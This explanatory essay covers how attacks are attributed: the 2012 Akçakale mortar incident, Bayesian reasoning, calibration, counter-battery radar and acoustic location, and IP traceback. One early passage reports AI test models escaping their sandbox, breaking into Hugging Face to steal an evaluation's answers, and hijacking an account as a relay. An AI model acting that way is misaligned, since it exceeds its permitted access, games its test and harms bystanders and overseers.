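# Inferring where an attack came from, and when an AI may act on the answer

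## What it means to say where an attack came from

An attribution is a conclusion about the source of an attack. The source may be a place, a machine, the person operating the machine, or the government or group that sponsored the operation. To locate the source of shellfire, armies often use counter-battery radar, which tracks a shell or mortar bomb in flight and estimates its point of origin, the position on the ground it was fired from. Defenders of computer networks use trace-back, which follows traffic through routers and relays towards the machine that sent it. They also compare the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), roughly its habits of work, with those of known groups. In both fields, defenders infer the cause from its effects, and software now does a good part of the inferring.

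### One shell and one intrusion

On 3 October 2012 a mortar bomb from Syria killed five civilians in the Turkish border town of Akçakale. The Turkish prime minister's office said Turkish forces had "responded immediately" with artillery against "places in Syria identified by radar" (Reuters, 2012).

Nobody doubted that a round had landed, and the radar, if it worked properly, showed where it was fired from, but not who fired it. Rebels controlled Tal Abyad, the Syrian town just across the border, and government forces were shelling it, according to a news agency report carried in The Times of Israel's *Turkish artillery fires into Syria for fifth straight day*, so both sides had forces in the area. Two days after the attack, White, Cagaptay and Tabler (2012) wrote in *Military Implications of the Syria-Turkey Border Incident* that Syrian government forces had "reportedly" fired the round.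 By then Turkish fire had killed several Syrian soldiers, according to activists and security sources cited by Reuters (2012). Even if government soldiers did fire the round, the radar could not show whether they were aiming at Turkey or had overshot the rebels in Tal Abyad, because they could have fired from the same place in either case.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an attacker had used a malicious dataset to run code on its servers, stolen credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack. The company did not know which model powered the agents, and it did not name anyone as responsible.

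Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. During an internal test of hacking skill, and without orders from any hostile party, they had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. They had also taken over an account on another service and used it as a relay, so a defender could easily have traced the traffic back to a bystander.

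### A chain of questions

"Who did it?" is a chain of at least four questions. Was there an attack? What place or machine did it come from? Who operated the weapon or machine? On whose orders did they act?

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin's essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, separates the steps in tracing a computer attack. Lin first asks whether a computer misbehaved because of an attacker, a bug or a user's mistake, a question people tend to skip. In one of his examples, a spreadsheet vanishes from an employee's drive, and the logs show that his supervisor's computer deleted it the evening before. The logs identify the machine, but they don't show whether the supervisor deleted the file and is lying or has forgotten, whether someone tricked her, or whether someone logged in as her.

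His longer example begins with an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose owner is 84 years old and knows nothing about it. A man in Greece has taken over that computer. He is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, and the head of the group is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Investigators could know all these facts for certain and still disagree about whether Greece, China, the crime group or Russia is responsible, because what counts as responsibility depends partly on the law and politics of the day.

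Attribution becomes less certain at each step from machine to operator to sponsor. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure of the machine, 80% sure of the operator if the machine is right, and 70% sure of the sponsor if the operator is right. The probability that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 53%. A report can therefore begin with a 95% finding about a machine and end by naming a government when the full attribution is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

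The multiplication assumes that the evidence for each link depends on the link before it, which isn't always true. For example, a spy in a ministry may learn of an order directly. A broad answer can also be easier to get right than a narrow one. *AURA* (2025) tested language models that are now old. The best one picked the right hacking group from more than 150 in 63% of cases, and all the models did better at naming the right country.

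How far along the chain a defender must trace an attack depends on the purpose. Lin's rule of thumb is that a defender must identify the machine to stop the damage, the person to prosecute, and the party ultimately responsible to deter. At Akçakale, a defender could silence the mortar knowing only its position, but would need to know that a government's men fired it before punishing that government.

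Some investigators deliberately stop short of identifying who carried out an attack. Monitors in Ukraine from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) examined craters in one shelled neighbourhood and concluded that 120 mm mortars and 122 mm artillery had fired from the north-west, but did not identify who had fired them. After an explosion killed one of the mission's paramedics, an independent team established the facts of the blast, but its mandate excluded determining criminal responsibility, according to the OSCE.

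### Four ways to go wrong

A defender can report an attack that never happened, as when a radar registers a false target (a weapon firing where none fired). A defender can also trace a real attack to the wrong place or machine, name the wrong party, or fail to name anyone. In September 2021, for example, OSCE monitors found fresh craters beside houses but could not tell what weapon had made them or from which direction it had fired (OSCE, 2021).

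Reducing either of the last two errors tends to increase the other. A blank leaves the victim with nobody to stop or punish. A wrong name can be worse. *Honing Cyber Attribution* includes a warning that false accusations between governments can feed "self-reinforcing animosity". A system that must always answer will give more wrong names. According to *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), attribution software that assumes a closed list of known groups tends to assign a new attacker to whichever known group looks most similar. The Hugging Face intrusion came from another company's test models, which were in no catalogue of hacking groups, so software limited to such a list could not have named the right attacker.

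### From a clue to a probability

Clues rarely settle an attribution alone, so the analyst needs a way to turn a clue into a probability. Bayes' rule does this. In words: take all the attacks that show the clue, and ask what share of them group A committed. In symbols, with *E* for the clue and a vertical bar for "given":

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(E \mid A)\,P(A) + P(E \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

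Suppose a piece of code appears in 80% of group A's attacks and 10% of everyone else's, and A commits 20% of all attacks. Out of 100 attacks, A commits 20, and 16 of those contain the code. Others commit 80, and 8 of those contain it. That makes 24 attacks with the code, 16 of them A's, so the probability that A is behind any one of them is 16/24, or about 67%. The defender needs this figure, which is easy to confuse with the 80% probability that an attack by A contains the code.

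The 20% is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the clue. Here it comes from a base rate, which is how common something is overall. If A commits only 2% of attacks, the same code raises the probability that A is responsible to only about 14%. Where no count of past attacks exists, analysts have to get a prior some other way. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes narrowing the suspects to states with the capacity and the incentive to use hired hackers before considering the features of the attack.

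When true matches are rare, even a good method can pick mostly false ones. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) describes software that scores how likely two attacks on AI agents are to belong to the same campaign. Given one true pair and one false pair, it scores the true one higher about 82% of the time. But only 1,728 of the 1,999,000 possible pairs were true, about one in 1,157, and only 2 of the software's 20 top-scoring pairs were right. That is still more than a hundred times better than picking pairs at random.

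Independent clues together can justify more confidence than any one of them alone. Lin imagines several radars that each detect a target at the same spot with low confidence. If the radars work independently, they are unlikely to all be wrong. In the example of group A, a second independent clue as strong as the code would raise the probability from 67% to 94%. The second clue adds nothing if both come from one copied toolkit, or if someone planted both.

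The percentages used in the rule can also change. Attribution by TTPs assumes that groups have distinguishable habits. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) questions whether this will hold once AI agents run attacks, partly because published plans already describe how to imitate known groups. If imitators raised the code's frequency among other attackers from 10% to 40%, the probability that A was responsible, given that the code was found, would be 33%.

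### When confidence deserves belief

"Confidence" has two meanings here. In machine learning, it is a number a system attaches to an answer, such as 0.8. US intelligence analysts label their judgements as high, moderate or low confidence, based mostly on the quality of the information, and the guidelines that Lin quotes warn that even high-confidence judgements may be wrong. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that the states it studied publicly gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances.

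Stating confidence as a number lets people check it. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that prove true, so about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. Here is an invented record of 100 attributions that were later confirmed or refuted.

| Stated confidence | Attributions | Proved right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
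| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each row weighted by the number of answers in it. In the notation of *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), where *B* is a bin (a row of the table) and *n* the total number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

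For the table this gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no gap. This low average obscures the largest gap, which is in the bottom row, among the answers a defender is most likely to act on. For applications where large errors have serious consequences, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests also looking at the maximum calibration error, which here is 0.20.

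Calibration is also different from ranking. The forecaster in the table ranks fairly well, because answers with higher confidence are right more often, even though the highest confidence figures are inflated. A second forecaster who made the same 100 attributions with 66% confidence each time would have an ECE of exactly zero, because 66 of them are right, but nobody could use those numbers to pick out the right answers. An analyst deciding which cases to check first needs ranking, and anyone who treats "95%" as a one-in-twenty risk of hitting the wrong party also needs calibration.

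Current models' confidence can differ widely from their accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six models tried to match three answers to their authors. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, so it was heavily underconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 64%. It was still wrong in more than a third of cases, and matching averages can hide overconfidence on some answers and underconfidence on others. Three other models did about as well as guessing but reported confidence of 73–88%.

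Good calibration on one task doesn't carry over to the next either. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimating how well AI agents would do on hacking benchmarks had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.016 to 0.041. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) measured an ECE of 0.53 to 0.94 for the stated confidence of models extracting attackers, software flaws and techniques from intrusion reports, although how often a model repeated an answer across reruns did help to rank the answers. Calibration therefore has to be measured for each model on each task.

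### Less time to be wrong in

Lin argues that high-confidence attribution and prompt attribution are each feasible, but "what is hard is prompt high-confidence attribution." Early judgements rest on less information, and a full cyber attribution may take weeks or months.

Automation shortens the time between inference and action. Turkey fired back on the day of the attack. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, but it learned the operator's name only later, from the operator. The system in *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) takes about 160 seconds to turn a malware sample into intelligence that other defenders can use, and it passed only 48 of 489 items as fit for automatic enforcement. Without such a filter, a machine can act on the first link of the chain before anyone has examined the second. If it fires at the wrong coordinates,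 a correction five days later comes too late for the people there.

Several kinds of evidence can help show how often such inferences fail, and each has different limits. Calculations can show how a small error in tracking a shell becomes a large error in the estimated launch point, but they can't identify who was there. Controlled tests give actual error rates because the testers know the right answer, but those rates apply only to the conditions tested. Reports of real cases show how attributions go wrong outside tests, though they are a poor guide to frequency because people tend to write up disasters and disputes. Audits can compare a system's past conclusions with evidence that emerged later, if there is any. Experiments with people test for a different risk, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

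## Calculating a firing point from a trajectory

A counter-battery radar locates a gun by tracking its shell in the air. Software calculates the firing point from a few seconds of flight, so the radar needs a clear line of sight to the shell but not to the gun, which may be behind a hill. The U.S. Army's *Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2015) describes the procedure for two radars, the AN/TPQ-36 and the longer-ranged AN/TPQ-37.

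### From echo to coordinates

The radar first sweeps a beam along the skyline, forming what artillery soldiers call a search fence. When an object crosses the fence, the software works out its range, direction, elevation and speed, predicts where it will be a moment later, and directs another beam there. A shell follows a ballistic path, meaning only gravity and the air act on it after launch, so the software rejects objects that move in any other way.

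The radar then tracks the objects that pass. An echo counts as a full measurement only if it lies within 75 m of the predicted range and within about a degree of the predicted direction. The AN/TPQ-36 tracks a shell for three to five seconds and the AN/TPQ-37 for five to eight. Both radars accept only objects that are still climbing when they are looking for hostile fire.

Next, the software fits a model of flight to the measurements. Crus, da Silva and Apolinário (2025), in *Enhanced Ballistic Trajectory Estimation from Radar Data Using the Cubature Kalman Filter*, use a common one, which treats the shell as a point:

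$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = -\frac{\rho\,S\,C_d}{2m}\,|\mathbf{v}|\,\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{g}$$

Here **v** is the shell's velocity, *ρ* the density of the air, *S* the shell's cross-section, *m* its mass and **g** gravity. The drag coefficient *C*<sub>d</sub> depends on the shell's shape and its speed relative to sound. The first term represents drag, which slows the shell, and the second represents gravity, which pulls it down. Given the shell's position and velocity at one moment, a computer can step this equation forwards in time to the impact or backwards towards the gun.

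Getting that position and velocity from noisy echoes is the hard part. *HOWLS LOCATER Computer Program* (Bayliss and Cosgrove, 1978) describes a program that estimates them by repeated correction. It starts with a rough guess, computes the path that would follow, and subtracts that path from the radar's measurements. It then solves for the small change to the guess that would best remove the differences, giving precise measurements more weight, and repeats from the improved guess. Bayliss and Cosgrove generally stopped it once the correction to the position fell below half a metre. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, this amounts to weighted least squares, which finds the path with the smallest weighted total of squared differences.

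A Kalman filter does a similar job one echo at a time. It keeps a running estimate of the shell's position and velocity, and of the uncertainty in each. Before each new echo, it predicts where the shell should be. It then moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction to the measurement, and moves it further when the prediction is less certain than the measurement.

The filter's earliest estimates rest on very little data, yet they cover the part of the track nearest the gun. A smoother works back through the track, using the later estimates to revise the early ones. Naidu, Girija and Raol (2006), in *Estimation of Launch and Impact Points of a Flight Trajectory*, simulated a target moving at constant velocity for 50 seconds and gave their software only data from the middle ten seconds. When they extrapolated back to the starting point from the filter's first estimate, one coordinate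 was off by more than 1,400 m. Using the smoothed estimate instead reduced that error to about 4 m.

Finally, the software extends the fitted path backwards until it meets the ground. It needs a terrain map to find that point, because the same arc could come from a gun on a hilltop or from one further back in the valley behind it.

### How small errors grow

Two rules of thumb cover much of the geometry:

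$$e_{\text{side}} \approx d\,\varepsilon \qquad\qquad e_{\text{along}} \approx \frac{\Delta h}{\tan\theta}$$

The first gives the sideways error. If the software extrapolates over a distance *d* and has the shell's heading wrong by an angle *ε*, the estimated firing point is off to one side by about *d* times *ε*. An error of one milliradian (a thousandth of a radian) shifts the estimate by one metre for every kilometre, so an error of 2 milliradians over 3 km shifts it by 6 m.

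That sounds excellent, but *ε* is the error in the shell's estimated heading, which can be much larger than the error in the radar's own angles. Take a radar that measures direction to within 2 milliradians and a shell 14 km away. Each echo is then uncertain by about 28 m sideways. Suppose the radar takes 50 echoes while the shell covers 1,500 m, and for simplicity treat the path as a straight line seen from above. The standard deviation of the fitted heading, a measure of its typical error, is

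$$\sigma_{\text{heading}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{L}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}} = \frac{28}{1500}\sqrt{\frac{12}{50}} \approx 0.009$$

where *σ* is the uncertainty of one echo, *L* the length of the track and *n* the number of echoes. That is 9 milliradians, which gives a sideways error of about 27 m at a point 3 km back from the middle of the track. If the radar tracks for only half as long, *L* and *n* both halve, and the error nearly triples to 78 m.

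The second rule gives the error along the line of fire when the map has the wrong height. If the true ground is higher than the map shows by *Δh*, the software follows the path down too far and puts the gun too far back. The error is larger when the launch angle *θ* is small, because a shallow path covers more horizontal distance for the same drop in height.

| Height error | Gun at 20° | Howitzer at 45° | Mortar at 70° |
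|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 82 m | 30 m | 11 m |
| 152 m (500 feet) | 419 m | 152 m | 55 m |

The bottom row uses an example from the U.S. Army manual, in which the radar's computer uses a ground height of 1,000 feet but the weapon is at 1,500. The software corrects for the difference if it has accurate digital terrain data. Otherwise the operator has to enter the height.

Over short distances, an error in the drag figure has little effect on the calculated firing point, because it mostly changes when the shell passed each point on its path and bends the path itself only slightly. For a shell that leaves a gun at about 680 m/s and 20 degrees and loses 30 m/s every second, a 10% error in drag puts the gun only about 3 m out after four seconds of extrapolation, if the software has the shell's position and velocity right. The error grows with roughly the cube of the time, so tripling the time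 makes it about 27 times as large. The software can look up the drag if it knows the type of shell. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI has a program that derives drag coefficients from radar measurements of a projectile's speed.

Alternatively, the software can estimate drag from the track itself. But a headwind and extra drag both slow a shell, so they are hard to distinguish with only a few seconds of data, and Bayliss and Cosgrove advise against estimating both at once. If the program uses the wrong wind along the line of fire, it tends to arrive at a wrong drag that compensates, and the final location may barely change. An error in drag can't compensate for a wrong crosswind. Ground-level wind readings are also a poor substitute for readings higher up, where the wind is usually stronger and often blows in another direction.

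The basic assumption fails for rockets because a motor pushes them during the first part of the flight. The 70 mm rocket that Crus and colleagues simulated leaves its launcher at 98 m/s and reaches about 812 m/s when the motor burns out 1.17 seconds later. By then it has travelled roughly half a kilometre, and a model without thrust is wrong for that whole distance. The distance is longer for rockets with longer burns.

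Late detection, which a hill in front of the radar can cause, makes all of these errors worse because the software has to extrapolate over more of the flight. An older U.S. Army chapter, *Tactical Employment of Field Artillery Target Acquisition Assets*, notes that the sooner the radar picks up a projectile, the more accurate the location. Naidu and colleagues tested the effect on recorded data from a guided target flying ballistically for 125 seconds. With the whole flight, the standard deviation of the launch point was 21 m in each coordinate. When they removed ten seconds from each end, it rose to 534 m. Their general model had no drag term, so software with a proper model of the shell should lose accuracy more slowly.

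Bad radar echoes can also make the fitted path inaccurate. Signals that bounce off the ground distort the measured elevation, especially for low paths, and Bayliss and Cosgrove found points from passing aircraft mixed into the track of a shell. Because the fit minimises squared errors, a few outliers can shift the whole path. Bayliss and Cosgrove's program therefore discards points that lie too far from the rest.

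Errors in the radar's own position and alignment also affect the result. If the crew records the radar's position as 20 m too far east, every calculated gun position will also be 20 m too far east. An alignment error of one milliradian shifts the calculated position of a gun 14 km away by 14 m. More data reduces neither error. The Army's radars normally average detections that fall within 200 m of a known location, but this reduces only random scatter. Averaging can also merge two neighbouring guns into one point between them, so operators can turn it off.

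### Describing the scatter

The usual measure of error in an estimated firing point is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the true position that contains half of the estimates. If the errors are equally large in every direction and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the CEP is about 1.18*σ*.

Crus and colleagues used it to compare three versions of the Kalman filter. They simulated 100 tracks each of a mortar bomb, a howitzer shell and a rocket, fired 14 km from a radar with angular errors of 2 milliradians. The long-established extended Kalman filter, which replaces curves with straight-line approximations, had CEPs of 572 m for the mortar bomb, 214 m for the shell and 697 m for the rocket. The cubature Kalman filter, which follows a small set of trial points through the full equations, had CEPs of 142, 62 and 112 m. Changing only the algorithm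 therefore reduced the error by a factor of three to six. The conditions were favourable, because the software knew each projectile's drag exactly and the ground was flat.

Half the estimates fall outside the CEP, and they can fall farther out than a circular normal distribution predicts. For cannon at 20 km, the U.S. Army manual gives a maximum error of 70 m for half of the locations and 180 m for 90% of them. With a 70 m CEP, a circular normal distribution would put 90% within 128 m. A quoted radius is also hard to interpret without its percentage, because "CEP" doesn't always mean 50%. The older chapter, for example, gives the AN/TPQ-36 an accuracy standard of 100 m "CEP" with a 90% probability.

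A circle can also be the wrong shape for the error. Suppose the standard deviation is 82 m along the line of fire, because of uncertain terrain, and 6 m across it. The CEP is then about 55 m. A circle of that radius includes a house 40 m to one side of the estimated position, although the gun is almost certainly not there, since 40 m is more than six standard deviations. It leaves out a house 100 m further along the line of fire, where the gun could quite easily be. An error ellipse has a long axis and a short one, so it shows this difference and is much more useful than the CEP to someone deciding whether to fire back near houses.

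How small could the ellipse get with perfect software? The Cramér–Rao bound answers this. It measures how sharply the probability of the observed data changes as the unknown quantity changes, a measure called the Fisher information, *I*. If a small change in heading would make the observed echoes far less likely, the data pin the heading down well. For any unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average,

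$$\text{variance of the estimate} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{I}$$

For the straight track above, *I* is about *nL*²/12*σ*². The bound on the standard deviation is therefore the same 9 milliradians calculated earlier, so no unbiased method can do better than least squares. To improve on that, the operator would need a longer track, more echoes or a more precise radar.

The bound has two limitations. First, it assumes the flight model is correct, so the real error can be well above the bound if there is an unsuspected crosswind or the radar is misplaced. Second, it applies only to unbiased methods, so a method that uses an assumption from outside the data can have a smaller error than the bound. Bayliss and Cosgrove found this with the constant that describes how a shell's spin pulls it off course. With poor radar data, their estimates of the constant often had a standard deviation larger than the value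 itself. When they used a typical value instead, the weapon locations became more accurate, though this works only if the shell is in fact typical.

### Locating a gun by sound

Armies could locate guns long before they had radar. A gun's boom spreads outwards and reaches nearer microphones first. With the speed of sound *c* and distances *r*₁ and *r*₂ from the gun to two microphones, the difference in arrival time is

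$$\Delta t = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{c}$$

Every position that would produce this difference in arrival times at two microphones lies on one curve, a hyperbola. A third microphone gives a second curve, so we can locate the gun where the two cross without knowing when it fired.

Charles Nordmann, an astronomer at the Paris Observatory, developed systems of this kind in 1914, according to the International Encyclopedia of the First World War. Early microphones had trouble with shells that fly faster than sound, because the shell makes its own shock wave. William Tucker, a corporal working with the physicist Lawrence Bragg, solved this with a hot platinum wire stretched inside an ammunition box. The pressure pulse from the gun pushed air over the wire and cooled it, which changed its electrical resistance, while the shell's wave had almost no effect (IUCr's *Lawrence Bragg and WW1*). The equipment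 could measure time differences to within 0.01 seconds, and analysts could judge the calibre from how long the signal lasted (Acoustics Today's *Artillery Location in WWI*, 2020). By the end of the war, the method could place a gun to within 25 metres (Cosmos' *Australian Nobel laureate’s wartime inventions honoured by US Army physicist*).

That figure is plausible, at least on a calm day. Sound travels 3.4 m in 0.01 seconds, so a timing error of that size between two microphones a kilometre apart, facing a distant gun, shifts the calculated direction by 3.4 milliradians, or 27 m sideways at 8 km. Wind can cause a much larger error. Sound takes about 23 seconds to cover 8 km, and a 5 m/s wind carries it nearly 120 m in that time. Sound rangers who ignored the wind would place the gun that far downwind of its true position.

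In towns, echoes from a single shot can keep arriving for several seconds, according to *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), so the software has to pick out the pulse that came by the shortest path. That path is often not a straight line, because buildings are in the way. Microphone networks can use satellite navigation to get accurate positions and a shared clock. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (2026) describes a system meant for large areas where satellite navigation is poor.

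According to the U.S. Army manual, its acoustic arrays were too inaccurate for aiming artillery but good enough to help point a radar. A less accurate second sensor can still help if its errors differ from those of the first. The radar simulated by Crus and colleagues measures range to within 10 m, but at 14 km it is uncertain by 28 m sideways. A second radar looking from a right angle would measure range along the direction in which the first is weak. Weighting the two measurements by their precision would reduce the 28 m to about 9 m. Bayliss and Cosgrove saw this effect when they simulated two radars tracking the same shell. The estimated launch points formed a strip that was narrow in the direction in which the radars were measuring range.

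Sound can also be used to estimate the time of firing, which radar alone does not provide. A patent application on uspto.report describes running the radar track back in two ways, once until it meets the terrain and once until the firing time estimated from the sound. If the two positions are close, the system can treat the sound and the track as coming from the same shot. A map error moves only the first position, while the 10% drag error from earlier moves the first by about 3 m and the second by about 24 m. Agreement between the positions is therefore good evidence that both the map and the drag are about right. Agreement between two radars would not reveal an error in a terrain map they share.

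### Reading a crater

If no radar or microphone was running, investigators have only the crater to work from. A shell that lands at a slant throws soil and fragments out in a lopsided pattern, and its nose or tail may cut a furrow that points back along its path. Investigators find the axis of the pattern and take a compass bearing, which gives only a rough direction. An error of 5 degrees puts the line 350 m off at a distance of 4 km.

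Distance is harder. The slope of the furrow suggests how steeply the shell came down, but many combinations of speed and distance produce the same slope. If we ignore the air, a projectile that lands at an angle *θ* on level ground has travelled

$$R = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g}$$

where *v* is its launch speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A mortar bomb that lands at 60 degrees came from about 3.5 km away if it started at 200 m/s, and from about 7.9 km away if it started at 300 m/s. Mortar crews change the launch speed by adding or removing propellant, and the crater keeps no record of how much they used. Fragments can show the calibre and perhaps the model, which caps the range, and firing tables then give one possible distance for each propellant charge. Where a front line runs between 3.5 and 7.9 km away, the choice of charge decides which side fired.

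A second crater helps if it is well away from the first, because the bearings from the two craters cross near the weapon. This assumes that one weapon made both craters, which investigators usually have to argue from the timing and the fragments.

### What the coordinates leave out

Even a perfect calculation would give only a place and a time, not who fired. The U.S. Army's radars have a "hostile" mode, but that is a setting and doesn't establish that the fire came from an enemy. *Tactical Employment of Field Artillery Target Acquisition Assets*, an Army manual, warns that a radar can pick up friendly guns as enemy artillery if they fire at an unusual angle to it. To prevent this, officers mark censor zones on the map in advance. The manual says the radar reports nothing from these zones, even when a hostile weapon inside one is shelling friendly troops. The radar can therefore separate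 friendly from enemy fire only as far as people have marked the zones correctly.

The same manual describes critical friendly zones, which cover troops or places that a commander especially wants to protect. When the software predicts that a round will land in one, the radar automatically sends the staff who coordinate artillery a request to fire on the point of origin, unless the operator overrides it. Two calculated points, the origin and the impact, are enough to trigger the request. Neither shows who is near the weapon, because a mortar produces the same track in a school yard as in an empty field.

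A calculated firing point also goes out of date quickly. A truck-mounted mortar that leaves at 10 m/s is 600 m away after a minute, more than four times the cubature filter's largest CEP, while the people who live beside the firing point are probably still there. The manual suggests sending a drone to confirm or deny the radar's report. A drone can show whether there is still a weapon at the spot and whether people are nearby, but the crew can drive away before the drone arrives.

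## Tracing a network attack to a machine and a group

Internet traffic is less reliable evidence of where an attack came from than the path of an artillery shell, which the gun crew cannot control after firing. Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that each carry a destination address and a source address. The sending computer fills in both. Routers, the machines that pass packets between networks, need only the destination address. Many never check the source address, and routers normally keep no record of a packet after forwarding it. An attacker can therefore write in any source address.

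When an attacker forges the source address of their traffic, replies go to the forged address. Anyone who wants to log in to a machine and read its files needs those replies, so they generally have to use a real address, even if it's only a relay's. Forging is most useful for denial-of-service attacks, which don't depend on replies. These attacks flood a victim with so much traffic that it can't serve its users.

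In 2000, tracing a flood was mostly manual work. The victim looked for a feature that all the attack packets shared and called its internet provider. A technician set a filter for that feature on the nearest router to see which link the packets were arriving on, then repeated this at the router on the other end of that link. When the trail left the provider's network, someone had to persuade the next provider to help. The trace could continue only while the flood lasted.

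### Writing the route into the packets

Savage, Wetherall and colleagues, in *Practical Network Support for IP Traceback*, proposed that routers record the route in the packets they forward. If every router added its address to every packet, a single packet would show the whole path, but packets would grow along the way and routers would slow down. In their scheme, called probabilistic packet marking, each router therefore marks only a small random share of packets, and the victim pieces the path together from many of them.

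In the main version, a mark has a start address, an end address and a distance. When a packet arrives, the router starts a new mark with probability *p* by writing its own address into the start field and setting the distance to zero, which wipes out any earlier mark. Otherwise, it checks the existing distance. If the distance is zero, the previous router has just started a mark, so this router writes its own address into the end field, which completes the record of one link. It then adds one to the distance, whether or not the distance was zero.

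The victim sorts the marks by distance. Marks at distance zero identify the nearest router, those at distance one identify the link just beyond it, and so on back towards the attacker.

How many packets does this take? A mark from the farthest of *d* routers arrives only if that router makes it and none of the other *d* − 1 routers overwrites it. The probability of that is *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*d*−1</sup>. With ten routers and *p* = 0.04 it is 2.8%, or one packet in 36. But the victim needs a mark from every router, which is like buying packs of cards until the set is complete. This takes longer by a factor of roughly ln *d*, so the average number of packets is at most about

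$$\frac{\ln d}{p(1-p)^{d-1}} = \frac{2.303}{0.04 \times 0.693} \approx 83$$

The formula omits a constant of about 0.58 that should be added to ln *d*. Including it gives about 104 packets, and Savage and colleagues give 108. A flood can deliver that many in a fraction of a second.

Fitting the marks into packets was harder, because a full mark takes 72 bits and the packet header had no spare space. Savage and colleagues reused a 16-bit field that receivers need only when a packet has been split on the way, which happened to fewer than 0.25% of packets. They compressed each mark and cut it into eight fragments to fit this field. Reconstructing the ten-router path then takes nearly 1,300 packets on average. In their simulations, most paths took between 1,000 and 2,000 packets, and even the longest rarely took more than 4,000.

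### Forged marks

An attacker who can forge a packet's source address can also forge a mark. If each of ten routers on the path marks a packet with probability *p* = 0.04, about 66% of packets reach the victim unmarked by any router, still carrying whatever the attacker wrote in the marking field.

The distance counter limits what an attacker can forge. Every router on the way either overwrites a forged mark or adds one to its distance, so any forged mark that reaches the victim has a distance at least as large as the attacker's own. The attacker therefore can't insert a false router between themselves and the victim, but they can invent routers farther out, so that the true path seems to continue beyond the attacker to several different places.

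In 2001 Park and Lee, in *On the Effectiveness of Probabilistic Packet Marking for IP Traceback*, worked out how many false origins an attacker can create this way. To be convincing, each false link has to turn up as often as the real link nearest the attacker. The attacker controls a share (1 − *p*)<sup>*d*</sup> of the packets, and the real link appears in a share *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*d*−1</sup>. Dividing one by the other gives the number of false origins:

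$$m = \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p} - 1$$

For *p* = 0.04, that is 24 false origins, each as likely as the true one. A larger *p* allows fewer false origins but makes marks from distant routers rarer. With *p* = 0.5, the attacker could create only one false origin, but on a path of 25 routers, a mark from the farthest would arrive in one packet in 34 million.

Park and Lee found that the victim can usually narrow a single attacker down to between two and five equally likely sites if the routers use the largest *p* that still lets the victim expect at least one mark from the farthest router. That would be good enough for blocking the traffic but a poor basis for punishing anybody, since all but one of the sites are innocent.

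The results are much worse when the attacker spreads the flood over many machines. Park and Lee's formulas allow about two false origins for a flood of 100,000 packets from one machine 25 routers away. If 500 machines send 200 packets each instead, each machine can create about seven false origins, for a total of about 3,500. Paruchuri, Durresi and Jain found in *On the (in)effectiveness of probabilistic marking for IP traceback under DDoS attacks* that random forged marks are enough to impede the trace, so the attacker doesn't need to calculate anything.

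The victim can rule out some false paths, such as those that pass through a company's private network and out again into an internet provider's, because real traffic generally doesn't do this. Savage and colleagues also suggested that routers include a secret in each mark, which the victim could later check with the network's owner. This would expose forged marks, but the victim would again have to call network owners, which marking was meant to avoid.

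### Fingerprinting every packet

Packet marking needs many packets to trace an attack, but a single malformed packet can crash some computers. *Hash-Based IP Traceback* (Snoeren, Partridge and colleagues, 2001) describes a system that can trace one packet. Its routers store a short fingerprint of every packet they forward, without changing the packet.

The fingerprint comes from 28 bytes, taken from the packet's header and the start of its contents, that normally stay the same along the route. The router stores it in a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether an item is in a set. The table starts as a long row of zeros. For each packet, the router uses several formulas, called hash functions, to turn the 28 bytes into seemingly random positions in the row, then sets the bits there to one. To check later whether a packet passed, the system recalculates its positions. If any of those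 bits is still zero, the packet didn't pass. If they are all one, it probably did, but other packets may have set the same bits.

With *k* hash functions and *n* packets in a table of *b* bits, the probability of such a false positive is about

$$P \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/b}\right)^k$$

With three hash functions and five bits per packet, about 45% of the bits in a full table are ones, so the chance that three random positions all hold ones is 0.45³, or about 9%. With eight hash functions and twelve bits per packet, the chance that all eight positions hold ones is 0.3%.

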